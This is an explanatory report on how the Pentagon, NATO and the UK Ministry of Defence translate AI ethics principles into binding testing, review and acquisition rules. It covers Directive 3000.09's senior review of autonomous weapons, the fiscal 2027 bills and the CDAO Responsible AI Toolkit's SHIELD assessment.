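# How defence organisations turned AI ethics principles into testing and acquisition requirements

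## What are military AI principles, and what would make them binding?

Military AI principles are short lists of ethical commitments that defence organisations have adopted for the AI they develop, buy and use. The US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, adopted five principles in February 2020. NATO adopted six in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence adopted five in June 2022. The principles apply to systems that help select targets, and also to software that predicts when an engine part will fail, sorts intelligence images or ranks officers for promotion.

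An engineer can learn from a list of AI ethics principles what the organisation values, but not what she must hand over, to whom, or what happens if she doesn't. A requirement is narrower than a principle. It is a rule that obliges a named person to do or show something before the military may buy a system, field it (issue it to units for operational use) or use it. Since 2020, defence organisations have been trying to turn principles into requirements through directives, test procedures, toolkits, contracts and audits.

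### The three lists

The American list came first, and the other two resemble it. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, published the draft as *AI Principles* in October 2019, after a year of public listening sessions, expert meetings and exercises with DoD staff. Congress also contributed through its defence authorization act for 2019, which gave a senior official the job of developing ethical and legal policies for military AI. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence worked for 18 months with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, and consulted more than 100 people, including critics of defence, according to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). NATO drew on its members' existing principles and called the result a baseline for them.

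The headings below come from the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, NATO's 2021 AI strategy and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022).

| Subject | DoD, February 2020 | NATO, October 2021 | UK, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and Accountability | Responsibility |
| Understanding and records | Traceable | Explainability and Traceability | Understanding |
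| Testing and dependability | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias Mitigation | Bias and Harm Mitigation |
| Detecting faults and switching off | Governable | Governability | No separate item |
| Law | No separate item | Lawfulness | No separate item (preamble only) |
| Effects on people | No separate item | No separate item | Human-Centricity |

All three organisations share the principles in the first four rows. Each wrote of "unintended" bias, a qualifier the Board had explained by arguing that DoD should want a targeting system that leans towards enemy combatants and away from civilians. Only NATO lists lawfulness as a principle, though the British preamble describes existing legal duties as the foundation for its principles. Only the British list includes human-centricity, which requires staff to assess a system's effects on everyone it touches, including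 the targets of military action, while "taking account of military necessity". DoD and NATO both explicitly commit to being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The British list does not, and the nearest British text requires people to define how they exercise control throughout a system's life.

The wording below the headings changed in important ways. The Board wanted human beings to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI systems, but DoD dropped the outcomes. DoD also changed "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize" and replaced robustness with effectiveness among the qualities to test, though it strengthened the Board's "should" to "will". NATO kept robustness, and the British kept accountability for outcomes. CDEI and the Ministry wrote the British list together but published different versions of the reliability principle in the same week.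 CDEI's summary called for systems to be demonstrably safe and for regular audits. The Ministry's headline sentence includes neither, although its explanatory text calls for regular testing. These organisations would have taken more care over the wording if the principles could have stopped a programme.

Much of the agreement also depends on the word "appropriate". DoD staff are to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, NATO's members are to allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, and the people who work with British systems are to understand them appropriately. None of the three lists requires a person to approve each action. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that setting a system's operating limits in advance can count as human control, and gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the defences may have to fire faster than a human could react. Most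 of the work of applying the principles is deciding what is appropriate for a given system, which the lists leave to others. The Board also acknowledged that one principle may override another in some contexts, but offered no general rule for when.

### How a military buys a system

Acquisition is the process by which a military defines a need, then develops or buys, tests, fields and maintains a system to meet it. The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a set of questions and software tools for AI projects, describes the early steps. Users identify an operational need, such as analysts receiving more drone video than they can watch, and describe what a solution must do. A requirements office translates that description into functions, and acquisition staff translate the functions into performance specifications. A programme manager then oversees the team, in-house or under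 contract, that builds or supplies the system. Buyers also call the users' description a "requirement", but it does not bind a supplier until it is written into a contract.

Testing comes in two main forms. Engineers do developmental testing during design, to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, real users operate the system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it does its job in the mission. Specialists call all of this work TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It is meant to show that a team built a system correctly and that the system does what its users need. Officials then decide whether to produce and field it. Procurement of large items such as armoured vehicles usually starts after an approval called Milestone C, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Defense Primer*. Software that runs on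 official US networks also needs a security approval called an authorization to operate (ATO).

Updates come next, and AI makes them harder to fit into this sequence. A tank rarely gets a new engine, but a machine-learning model can change every time its developers retrain it on fresh data. The Board pointed out that retraining in effect produces a new model, which a unit in the field might receive within days. It warned that without automatic checks on data and settings, DoD risked accumulating errors across its systems.

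A principle can enter at any of these steps. If nobody writes reliability into the specification, the contractor has no duty to deliver it and the tester has nothing to measure against. The American steps are changing. In 2025 the US Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered an end to JCIDS, the joint process for approving what the services ask for. This removes a point at which an official outside the project could have asked about a principle. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, favours equipment that arrives sooner even when it does not meet every requirement, and calls for fewer test managers and more testers. The effect of this change depends on what the extra testers have to measure.

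### The legal review of new weapons

Legal review of new weapons is much older than the AI principles. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The UK Ministry of Defence puts all new weapons through such a review. It also holds that using a system that fails to meet the principles of distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality would breach international law. Distinction, the principle that AI challenges most, is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects.

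The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it has no treaty duty under Article 36. Pentagon lawyers still review new weapons under the department's own policy. In practice these reviews may look much like Britain's, but the Pentagon could end them by rewriting its policy, while Britain would have to breach or leave a treaty.

Legal review alone cannot make the AI principles binding. A tool that ranks officers for promotion is not a weapon, so it is never reviewed, and it is unclear whether a program that only flags vehicles for an analyst counts as a means of warfare. The review also assesses whether a weapon is lawful, not how well it works. A missile seeker that fails to detect half the enemy's tanks but never mistakes a bus for one may be lawful and still be useless. Lawyers also depend on test results, because nobody can judge whether a weapon complies with the principle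 of distinction without knowing how often it errs and under what conditions. If a system keeps learning after the review, those results become outdated. The Defense Innovation Board expected that engineers would have to verify such systems while they run, and thought this could have substantial policy implications for weapons that need a review.

### From statement to statute

The instruments that set out the principles can be ranked by how binding they are. A public statement, such as each of the three lists, is the least binding, because an organisation that ignores its own statement may damage its reputation but faces no other penalty. A guide adds advice on how to comply. A self-assessment is slightly more binding, because the project team has to answer questions and keep the answers. The US Department of Defense describes its Toolkit as voluntary and without legal or policy authority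 of its own. Some of the Toolkit's questions are labelled "gate", meaning that the team should settle them before moving to the next stage, but projects may have to define the pass marks themselves.

An internal directive binds staff because their superiors can enforce it. Examples are Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. In *Defence*, the defence minister Pollard (2025) told Parliament that JSP 936 requires every use of AI to address safety, ethical and legal considerations in line with the five principles. The leaders who issue a directive can also amend it, withdraw it or grant a waiver, which formally lifts a requirement in a particular case. A contract term applies to the supplier, whom a directive does not bind directly, and gives the government a legal remedy, provided that someone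 wrote the term in and is willing to enforce it. Statute ranks highest, since only the legislature can change it. NATO cannot legislate for its members, so it has relied on standards. In February 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) began work on a certification standard meant to turn the principles into what NATO (2023) called "concrete checks and balances".

The ranking is rough because a statute may demand very little, and a weak instrument can gain force from a strong one. For example, Directive 3000.09 requires projects to show that they have plans for consistency with the DoD principles, and a team may offer its Toolkit paperwork as proof. Four further questions therefore help in assessing any instrument: who is obliged, what evidence they must produce, who can refuse, and who outside the project checks.

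*Responsible AI*, a web page of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which wrote most of the Pentagon's guidance on the subject, states that DoD does not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned with the principles. This is a statement rather than a binding rule, because the page names no official who decides whether a system is aligned, no evidence that a project must submit and nobody who can reject it. The British responsibility principle is closer to a binding rule. It states that the duty holder (the official who manages activities that could put lives at risk) should not accept responsibility for a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. This gives the duty holder a reason to refuse, but the UK Ministry of Defence set no measure of sufficient control, and the ethics panel that scrutinises its approach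 is only advisory.

The rule on operational testing in the US Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* does far better on all four. It requires the Secretary of Defense to hold a major weapon programme at low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until initial operational testing is complete. Computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as a test. Testing cannot begin until the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's statutory test office, has approved the plan in writing. The contractor's employees may not take part unless they would also help to run the system in combat. The Director then sends the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress the same report, word for word, on whether the test was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat.

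Even so, the Director can reject the test plan but not the weapon. Once Congress has the report, officials may begin full production even if the report is damning. The rule also applies only to major programmes, and much AI reaches units as software far too small to qualify.

### What "reliable" would have to become

DoD's fourth principle commits the department to giving AI explicit, well-defined uses and to testing its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses across its whole life cycle. It is the closest of the five principles to a test specification, but a tester could not fail a system on it as written.

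Suppose a unit wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video. Someone must first write down its intended use, including which vehicles it should find, which camera and altitude it will work with, whether it will run in snow or at night, and what the analyst does with an alert. They then need a measure of effectiveness, which could be the share of vehicles found or the number of false alarms per hour. Both need limits, because tuning a detector to improve one usually worsens the other.

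Suppose the specification requires the software to find 90% of vehicles, and the tester has 300 independent sightings to try it on. If the pass mark is 270, software with a true rate of only 88% would pass by chance about one time in six. A stricter tester could require 279, which software with a true rate of exactly 90% would reach only about one time in twenty. A pass would then be good evidence that the true rate is above 90%, but software that truly finds 92% would fail about seven times in ten, to the developer's disadvantage. More sightings would make wrong verdicts less likely, but the test would cost more. Whether the soldier or the supplier should bear the risk of a wrong verdict is a policy choice that someone has to make in writing before the test.

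The test sightings must be ones the developer has not trained on, from terrain like that in which the unit will operate, and 300 frames from a single flight amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. Security needs a separate test in which people try to fool the software by disguising vehicles. If the software fails, a named official must be unable to approve fielding it without a recorded waiver. To cover the life cycle, the team must repeat the test after each retraining, and the unit must stop using the software if its performance in the field falls below a set minimum.

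Vehicle-spotting is easy to test because a person can look at the image and check whether it shows a tank. The Defense Innovation Board described harder cases in 2019. A system that makes predictions to support decisions and continually takes in new data may have no known right answers to score it against. For some learning systems, defining the domain of use can be very difficult, and where several AI systems feed one another, it may be impossible to test every combination adequately. A tester could still fail such a system for missing records or an undefined use, but would have no pass mark for accuracy, so the official deciding whether to field it would have much less evidence.

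## How does the Pentagon approve autonomous weapons?

For most weapons, an official decides on fielding within the ordinary acquisition process. For some autonomous weapons, the Pentagon adds a senior review, in which three of its top officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. Directive 3000.09 requires this review, and its latest public version is the Department of Defense's (DoD) *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, more than seven years before DoD adopted its AI principles, and DoD added the principles to the existing approval process in 2023. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often say it does.

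### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means use force against. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track targets, suggest which to hit first and steer itself on the final approach. The distinction depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

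Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what makes a group of targets "specific". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if a crew fires it at one column of tanks, and autonomous if the crew sends it to destroy any tank of a given model that it comes across. DoD counts homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous when crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The category of these missiles depends on how crews use them, so it cannot be determined from the hardware alone.

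The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes every system that is not a weapon, which is the most important exclusion for AI. For example, software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video and alerts an analyst would fall outside the directive unless it were part of a weapon, even if a commander ordered strikes based on its alerts.

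### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Developers must design every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

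Neither rule requires a person to approve each shot. CRS explains that judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and a commander may make all those decisions before launch. In an August 2018 paper, the US government defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

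A flexible standard is reasonable, because a ship's defence against incoming missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles near a village should not have to meet the same requirements. However, it gives a reviewer who thinks the level is too low little basis for objecting. Some of the directive's narrower duties help because a tester can check them. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from the operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

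### What the weapon must go through in testing

The testing duties apply to every weapon in scope, whatever its acquisition route and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. They are much broader than the statute on operational testing, which covers only major programmes. Teams must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and check for unplanned behaviour and resistance to cyberattack. If the weapon uses AI, they must also show that they can reprogram it quickly with new data to correct faults found in the field. After initial operational testing, DOT&E directs how teams collect further data and test later changes, to confirm that those changes have not weakened critical safety features.

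None of these requirements includes a pass mark. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which the Department of Defense defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department says this does not mean building a weapon that never fires, though that would be the safest. DOT&E approves operational test plans only for major programmes and others designated for its oversight, and the service that wants a smaller weapon also tests it.

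### Who signs, and when

The senior review comes on top of the testing, the legal review and the other approvals that any weapon needs.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
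| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow for it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that reprogramming is fast enough |
| Safety and security | The design addresses failures | Protections and a monitoring regime are in place |
| AI principles | Plans for consistency are in place | Deployment and use will be consistent |
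| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

All three officials must approve at each stage, so any one of them can stop the service from developing or fielding the weapon. A working group supports them and includes representatives from DOT&E, CDAO, the department's lawyers and the Joint Staff. DOT&E can advise through this group, but its approval is not required. Every member of the group is a federal employee or a serving member of the armed forces.

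The first review comes before formal development. For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision that opens full engineering work. For anything smaller, it starts after the preliminary design review. A developer can therefore build and fly a prototype before the three officials review it. The second review, before fielding, is harder to avoid because fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype. It does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

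Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review. The largest is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Two others are defensive weapons that an operator supervises and that attack only equipment, not people. One of these groups protects crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, and the other protects uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. These defensive exemptions make sense because the operator has so little time. The fourth group is weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

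A service may ask the working group whether its weapon needs a review, but it does not have to. Instead, the Department of Defense's acquisition guidance is supposed to require a programme to record why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. If a service wrongly classes an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous, the three officials may never hear of it.

### A loitering munition gets a new model

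Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The operator marks a square on a map, and the munition attacks any armoured vehicle its recognition model detects there. The operator has chosen an area and a class of target but not the particular vehicles, so the weapon is autonomous. No exemption applies because the weapon is lethal and attacks rather than defends.

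The Army submits the design before formal development, and the three officials approve it. The Army then develops and tests the munition. Two years later it submits the results, and the officials approve fielding the munition for use against armoured vehicles in open country. A year after that, the contractor replaces the recognition model.

Under the directive's flow chart, a weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process if it has an exemption or a previous approval that still covers it. The munition still has no exemption, so the Army must determine whether the previous approval covers the new version. It must compare the new version's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures with those of the approved version. A new review is necessary if the differences are so substantial that the approval doesn't cover the new version.

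If the contractor has only retrained the same model on more pictures of the same vehicles, the old approval probably still holds, though the Army must test the change. If the new model also attacks supply trucks, or the Army wants to use it in cities, the target set or the environment has changed and the munition should go back to the three officials.

It is difficult to decide whether a munition needs a new review when the Army replaces its model with a completely different one for the same vehicles in the same terrain. The new model will make different mistakes. The old one may have missed camouflaged tanks, while the new one finds them but sometimes takes a combine harvester for a tank. Whether the munition needs a new review depends on how officials worded their approval. The Army can argue that nothing relevant has changed if they approved a munition that attacks armoured vehicles in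 open country, but not if they approved a named version of the model with a stated error rate. The directive contains no measure of a substantial difference, so officials who want to review such changes need to say so in the first approval.

Timing is a second problem. If a modified weapon needs a new review, it must be reviewed before formal development and again before fielding, but a software replacement may have no Milestone B or preliminary design review to mark the start of development. The second deadline is clear because units may not receive the new model until the three officials have approved it, though they can keep using the old one in the meantime.

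If a war begins and commanders want the new model immediately, any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official, to waive the senior review because of "urgent military need". The testing duties, the standard of human judgment and the service's duty to carry out a legal review still apply. The power is nevertheless broad, because the Department of Defense does not define urgent need, set an end date for waivers or require a review once the emergency is over. Nothing in the text prevents one official from requesting a waiver after another has refused approval.

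### What the principles added in 2023

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a DoD news article, reported that the core of the directive had not changed, and that DoD had revised it because of advances in technology, changes in the security environment and the department's own reorganisation. The revision did remove the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", as FAS, a Washington research group, reported at the time. The 2023 definition refers only to an "operator", which the directive's glossary defines as a person.

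The AI principles were the more important addition. The 2023 text reproduces all five and requires the design, development, deployment and use of AI in these weapons to be consistent with them. The three officials must also verify this consistency at each review. The directive assigns CDAO, which did not exist in 2012, to work with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into effect. The principles lacked such requirements, and the directive does not supply them.

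The ethics principles are the weakest items on the reviewers' list. Officials must verify before fielding that the controls and training meant to preserve human judgment have been shown to work, but for the principles they must verify only that the AI's use "will be consistent", with no indication of what would prove it. An official who doubts that a munition's software is traceable can refuse to sign, so that principle has some force, but two officials could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same file. The principles also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, but these skip the senior review, so none of these officials has to check them against the principles.

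### What outsiders can see

According to CRS, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons have reached the senior review, how many the officials refused or how many received a waiver. Without these numbers, they cannot judge whether the review is strict or a formality.

Congress has required more disclosure in three successive defence authorization acts. Section 251 of the act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change. Section 1066 of the act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about waivers.

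It is less clear how quickly Congress will learn of a waiver. CRS describes section 1061 as requiring that Congress be notified of any waiver. But the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, which Representative Ilhan Omar offered in 2026, shows that section 1061 changed what the yearly report must contain. If waivers appear only in that report, the committees could learn of one many months after units began using the weapon. None of the three sections allows Congress to refuse a weapon.

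The Congressional Research Service counts roughly 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, one of the most prominent of these organisations, has argued that the directive's standard of human judgment is too vague and that a policy the Pentagon can waive or rewrite cannot replace a treaty. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who spoke for the 2023 revision, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the "fundamental approach in the directive remains sound". The US government has also defended the weapons themselves, arguing in March 2018 that automated target identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

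The argument from accuracy may well be right for some weapons, but it does not rebut the complaint about waivers. Officials need to see test results before they can approve a weapon for its accuracy, and a waiver lets units receive the weapon without that check. Human Rights Watch's point that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy has also looked stronger since the summer of 2026.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

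On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security agencies that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about September 3. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that it also directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Ten days later, DefenseScoop (2026) published details of a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego pressed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent harm to civilians in host countries, and whether adversaries might provoke accidents to turn allies against American bases. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

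No new version appears to have been published by early December 2026. An unpublished one could exist, because section 251 requires notice to the defence committees but not to the public. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best evidence of the current rule.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a new four-star headquarters to bring the military's drone programmes together, with initial operations by October 2027. Its planners want acquisition powers like those of a military service. According to their memo, the Secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not legislate. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. If the new command will buy its own weapons, a revised directive should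 add it to that list.

### Two bills for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law. In June 2026 it added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the committee also encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft specifies some of what human judgment involves by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also create a central repository for failures and near misses.

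According to Liang, the committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Their bill is therefore a good guide to the details, though the committee may have changed some of them. It is stricter than the directive in several ways:

- Approvals would expire after three years, so the loitering munition would eventually return for review even if nobody considered its new model a substantial change. Weapons that the Pentagon approved or exempted under the directive would also have to go through the new process.
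- The first review would come before prototyping, not only before formal development.
- DOT&E would have to ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions, whatever its size or acquisition route. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang noted, so it might have far more systems to examine with far fewer people.
- The department could not use AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or use autonomous weapons for lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

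In other ways the Coons-Reed bill is weaker. Three officials can now refuse a weapon at each stage. The bill would leave that power to one, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would verify weapons at both stages and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy, whose office currently receives requests for review, would lose any formal say. The bill has no general waiver of the review. But it would let the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering temporarily waive the updated legal review during a conflict or for a compelling national interest, whereas the directive's waiver leaves the service's duty of legal review in place.

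One clause would let the Secretary exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the department had reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would first have to notify the defence committees in Congress, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The Supreme Court struck down a veto by a single house of Congress in 1983, so this clause might not survive a legal challenge.

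The bill's scope is also unclear. Its review covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, but it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that recommends targets might need a full review or none, depending on how the Pentagon's lawyers read that exemption.

The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, Liang reported, but would leave more of the decisions to the department. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House draft also calls for guidelines on AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, including software for planning operations and developing targets. The draft goes beyond the 2023 directive here, because the directive covers such software only if it belongs to a weapon.

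The main difference between the bills is who would control the rule, the Pentagon under the House version or Congress under the Senate's. Under the Senate version, the Pentagon could still revise the directive within the limits of the statute and would still decide much of what "appropriate" means. Small Wars Journal's conclusion that the Senate provision would effectively override the rewrite President Trump ordered is therefore too strong.

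Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but on July 14 the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on July 22. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributed the opposition in both chambers mainly to Democrats' objections to the war in Iran. House leaders had also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it, and they could still drop the rules on autonomous weapons.

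## What do the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkits ask of a project?

DoD's AI principles apply even to a model that predicts engine failures, which does not go through the senior review. For projects like this, the department wrote worksheets and toolkits, sets of questions that a project team answers about its own system.

### From a memo to a web app

The Department of Defense (2021) set out how it would put the principles into practice in a memo that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed on May 26. The memo's six tenets covered governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the acquisition life cycle, requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and training. The tenet on requirements could have mattered most, because it would have put the principles into the documents that buyers and testers work from. Hicks directed staff to include responsible AI in all applicable AI requirements,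 including the joint ones that a council of senior officers approved, but in 2025 the department ordered an end to the joint process.

Hicks also created a working council, with members from the military services, the department's lawyers, its inspector general and DOT&E, and gave it 150 days, until October 2021, to finish a plan. She signed the plan in June 2022. The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) contains 64 lines of effort, each with an owner in the department. Most were jobs for the department's own offices, such as building tools and processes, rather than conditions that a project had to meet.

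The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which awards prototype contracts to commercial technology companies, began trying out the principles on its own projects in March 2020. In November 2021 it published guidelines written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A DIU spokesperson described them as "highly prescriptive and rooted in action", according to VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). The guidelines consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment that the vendor, the military customer and DIU's programme manager work through together. The worksheets cover who might use the technology, whom it might harm and how to avoid that harm, according to Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI*.

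DIU meant the worksheets for its own programmes. CDAO built on them for the whole department when it released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023, and later worked on a version with NATO. In December 2024, CDAO added a separate toolkit for generative AI, which is harder to assess with questions about intended use and error rates. An engine model has one job, and mechanics eventually find out whether its prediction was right, whereas a general-purpose language model may both draft contracts and summarise intelligence, tasks that have no single correct answer.

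### An engine model goes through SHIELD

The main part of the 2023 Toolkit is the SHIELD assessment, named for its six steps: Set Foundations, Hone Operationalizations, Improve and Innovate, Evaluate Status, Log for Traceability, and Detect via Continuous Monitoring. For example, the Air Force might apply these steps when buying a model that uses vibration data to predict when a bearing in a transport aircraft's engine will fail, so that mechanics can replace the bearing in time.

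The team begins by setting foundations, following CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. It looks up similar projects and past incidents, records which laws and policies apply and why, and identifies the people the system affects, such as mechanics and aircrew. It also defines the intended use and names a senior official who is accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks. The Air Force team might limit the model to scheduling maintenance on one type of engine, and rule out using it to declare an aircraft fit to fly.

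Honing means turning general worries into things the team can measure. The team rates the likelihood and impact of each risk using a companion guide, DAGR, and writes "statements of concern", notes of a sentence or two that it updates until the system retires. For example, the team might write that nearly all the training data came from aircraft at temperate bases, so the model may miss bearings worn by desert dust. CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* pairs a worry that new behaviour will emerge after deployment with possible remedies, such as assigning people to watch for it. The team also decides whether AI suits the job at all. The engine model would have to do better than simply replacing every bearing after a fixed number of flying hours.

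In the same step, CDAO asks which kind of error the team would rather minimise. Suppose the model checks 1,000 engines, 10 of which have a failing bearing. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the sound engines, it will raise about 59 alerts, about 50 of them false. Raising the alarm threshold would save the mechanics work but leave more failing bearings in flying aircraft. The team has to choose the balance itself, although CDAO promised benchmarks for common types of model in later versions of the Toolkit.

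The Improve and Innovate step covers development and buying. CDAO asks whether the acquisition requirements deal with documentation, usage rights, data formats and "access for model auditing". If the Air Force leaves audit access out of the contract, the contractor can later refuse to let testers examine the model. CDAO also asks whether buyer and supplier have agreed "who is responsible and who is accountable, depending on the scenario" if a purchased system goes wrong in use. For example, an engine might fail a week after the model rated it sound, and the contractor might blame a dirty sensor. Responsibility for sensors is much easier to settle before the contract is signed than after the failure. The team should also have budgeted for monitoring, retraining, routine audits and eventual retirement.

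To evaluate the model, the team tests each component alone and then the whole system. CDAO lists what the system should withstand, including natural disturbances, deliberate attack, changes in the data and human error. The team then tries the model in working conditions on the hardware that mechanics will use, trains the mechanics, and checks that the training worked.

Logging means setting up ways to report and investigate failures. CDAO asks about audit procedures, protection for whistleblowers, and whether the project has its security approvals. Once the model is in use, the team watches for changes that could make it less accurate, such as a new lubricant that alters the engine's vibrations. It also watches for mechanics losing the skill to spot a bad bearing themselves. The team needs a way to return to an older version or switch the model off, and CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*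 includes the question "Who decides when to deactivate the system?" This puts the principle of governability into practice, because an off switch is little use unless someone knows they are responsible for using it.

Each item in the assessment lists who should do what. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, explained that the "responsible" person does the work and the "accountable" person gives final approval, while others support them, advise or receive updates. The roles include programme managers, data scientists, test specialists, lawyers, ethics specialists and users. The programme manager therefore does not have to answer questions about data labelling that only an engineer understands. However, one person may fill several roles, so on a small team the same person could write an answer and approve it.

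### What the team holds at the end

If the engine team completes every step, it will have a substantial file:

- a definition of the model's permitted use, with the laws and policies that apply
- a risk assessment and an up-to-date list of statements of concern, each with a remedy and a way to measure progress
- a data card, which describes where the vibration data came from and how people labelled and altered them, and a similar card for the model
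- a table linking each version of the model to its test results
- the names of the people who monitor the model, investigate failures and decide when to switch it off
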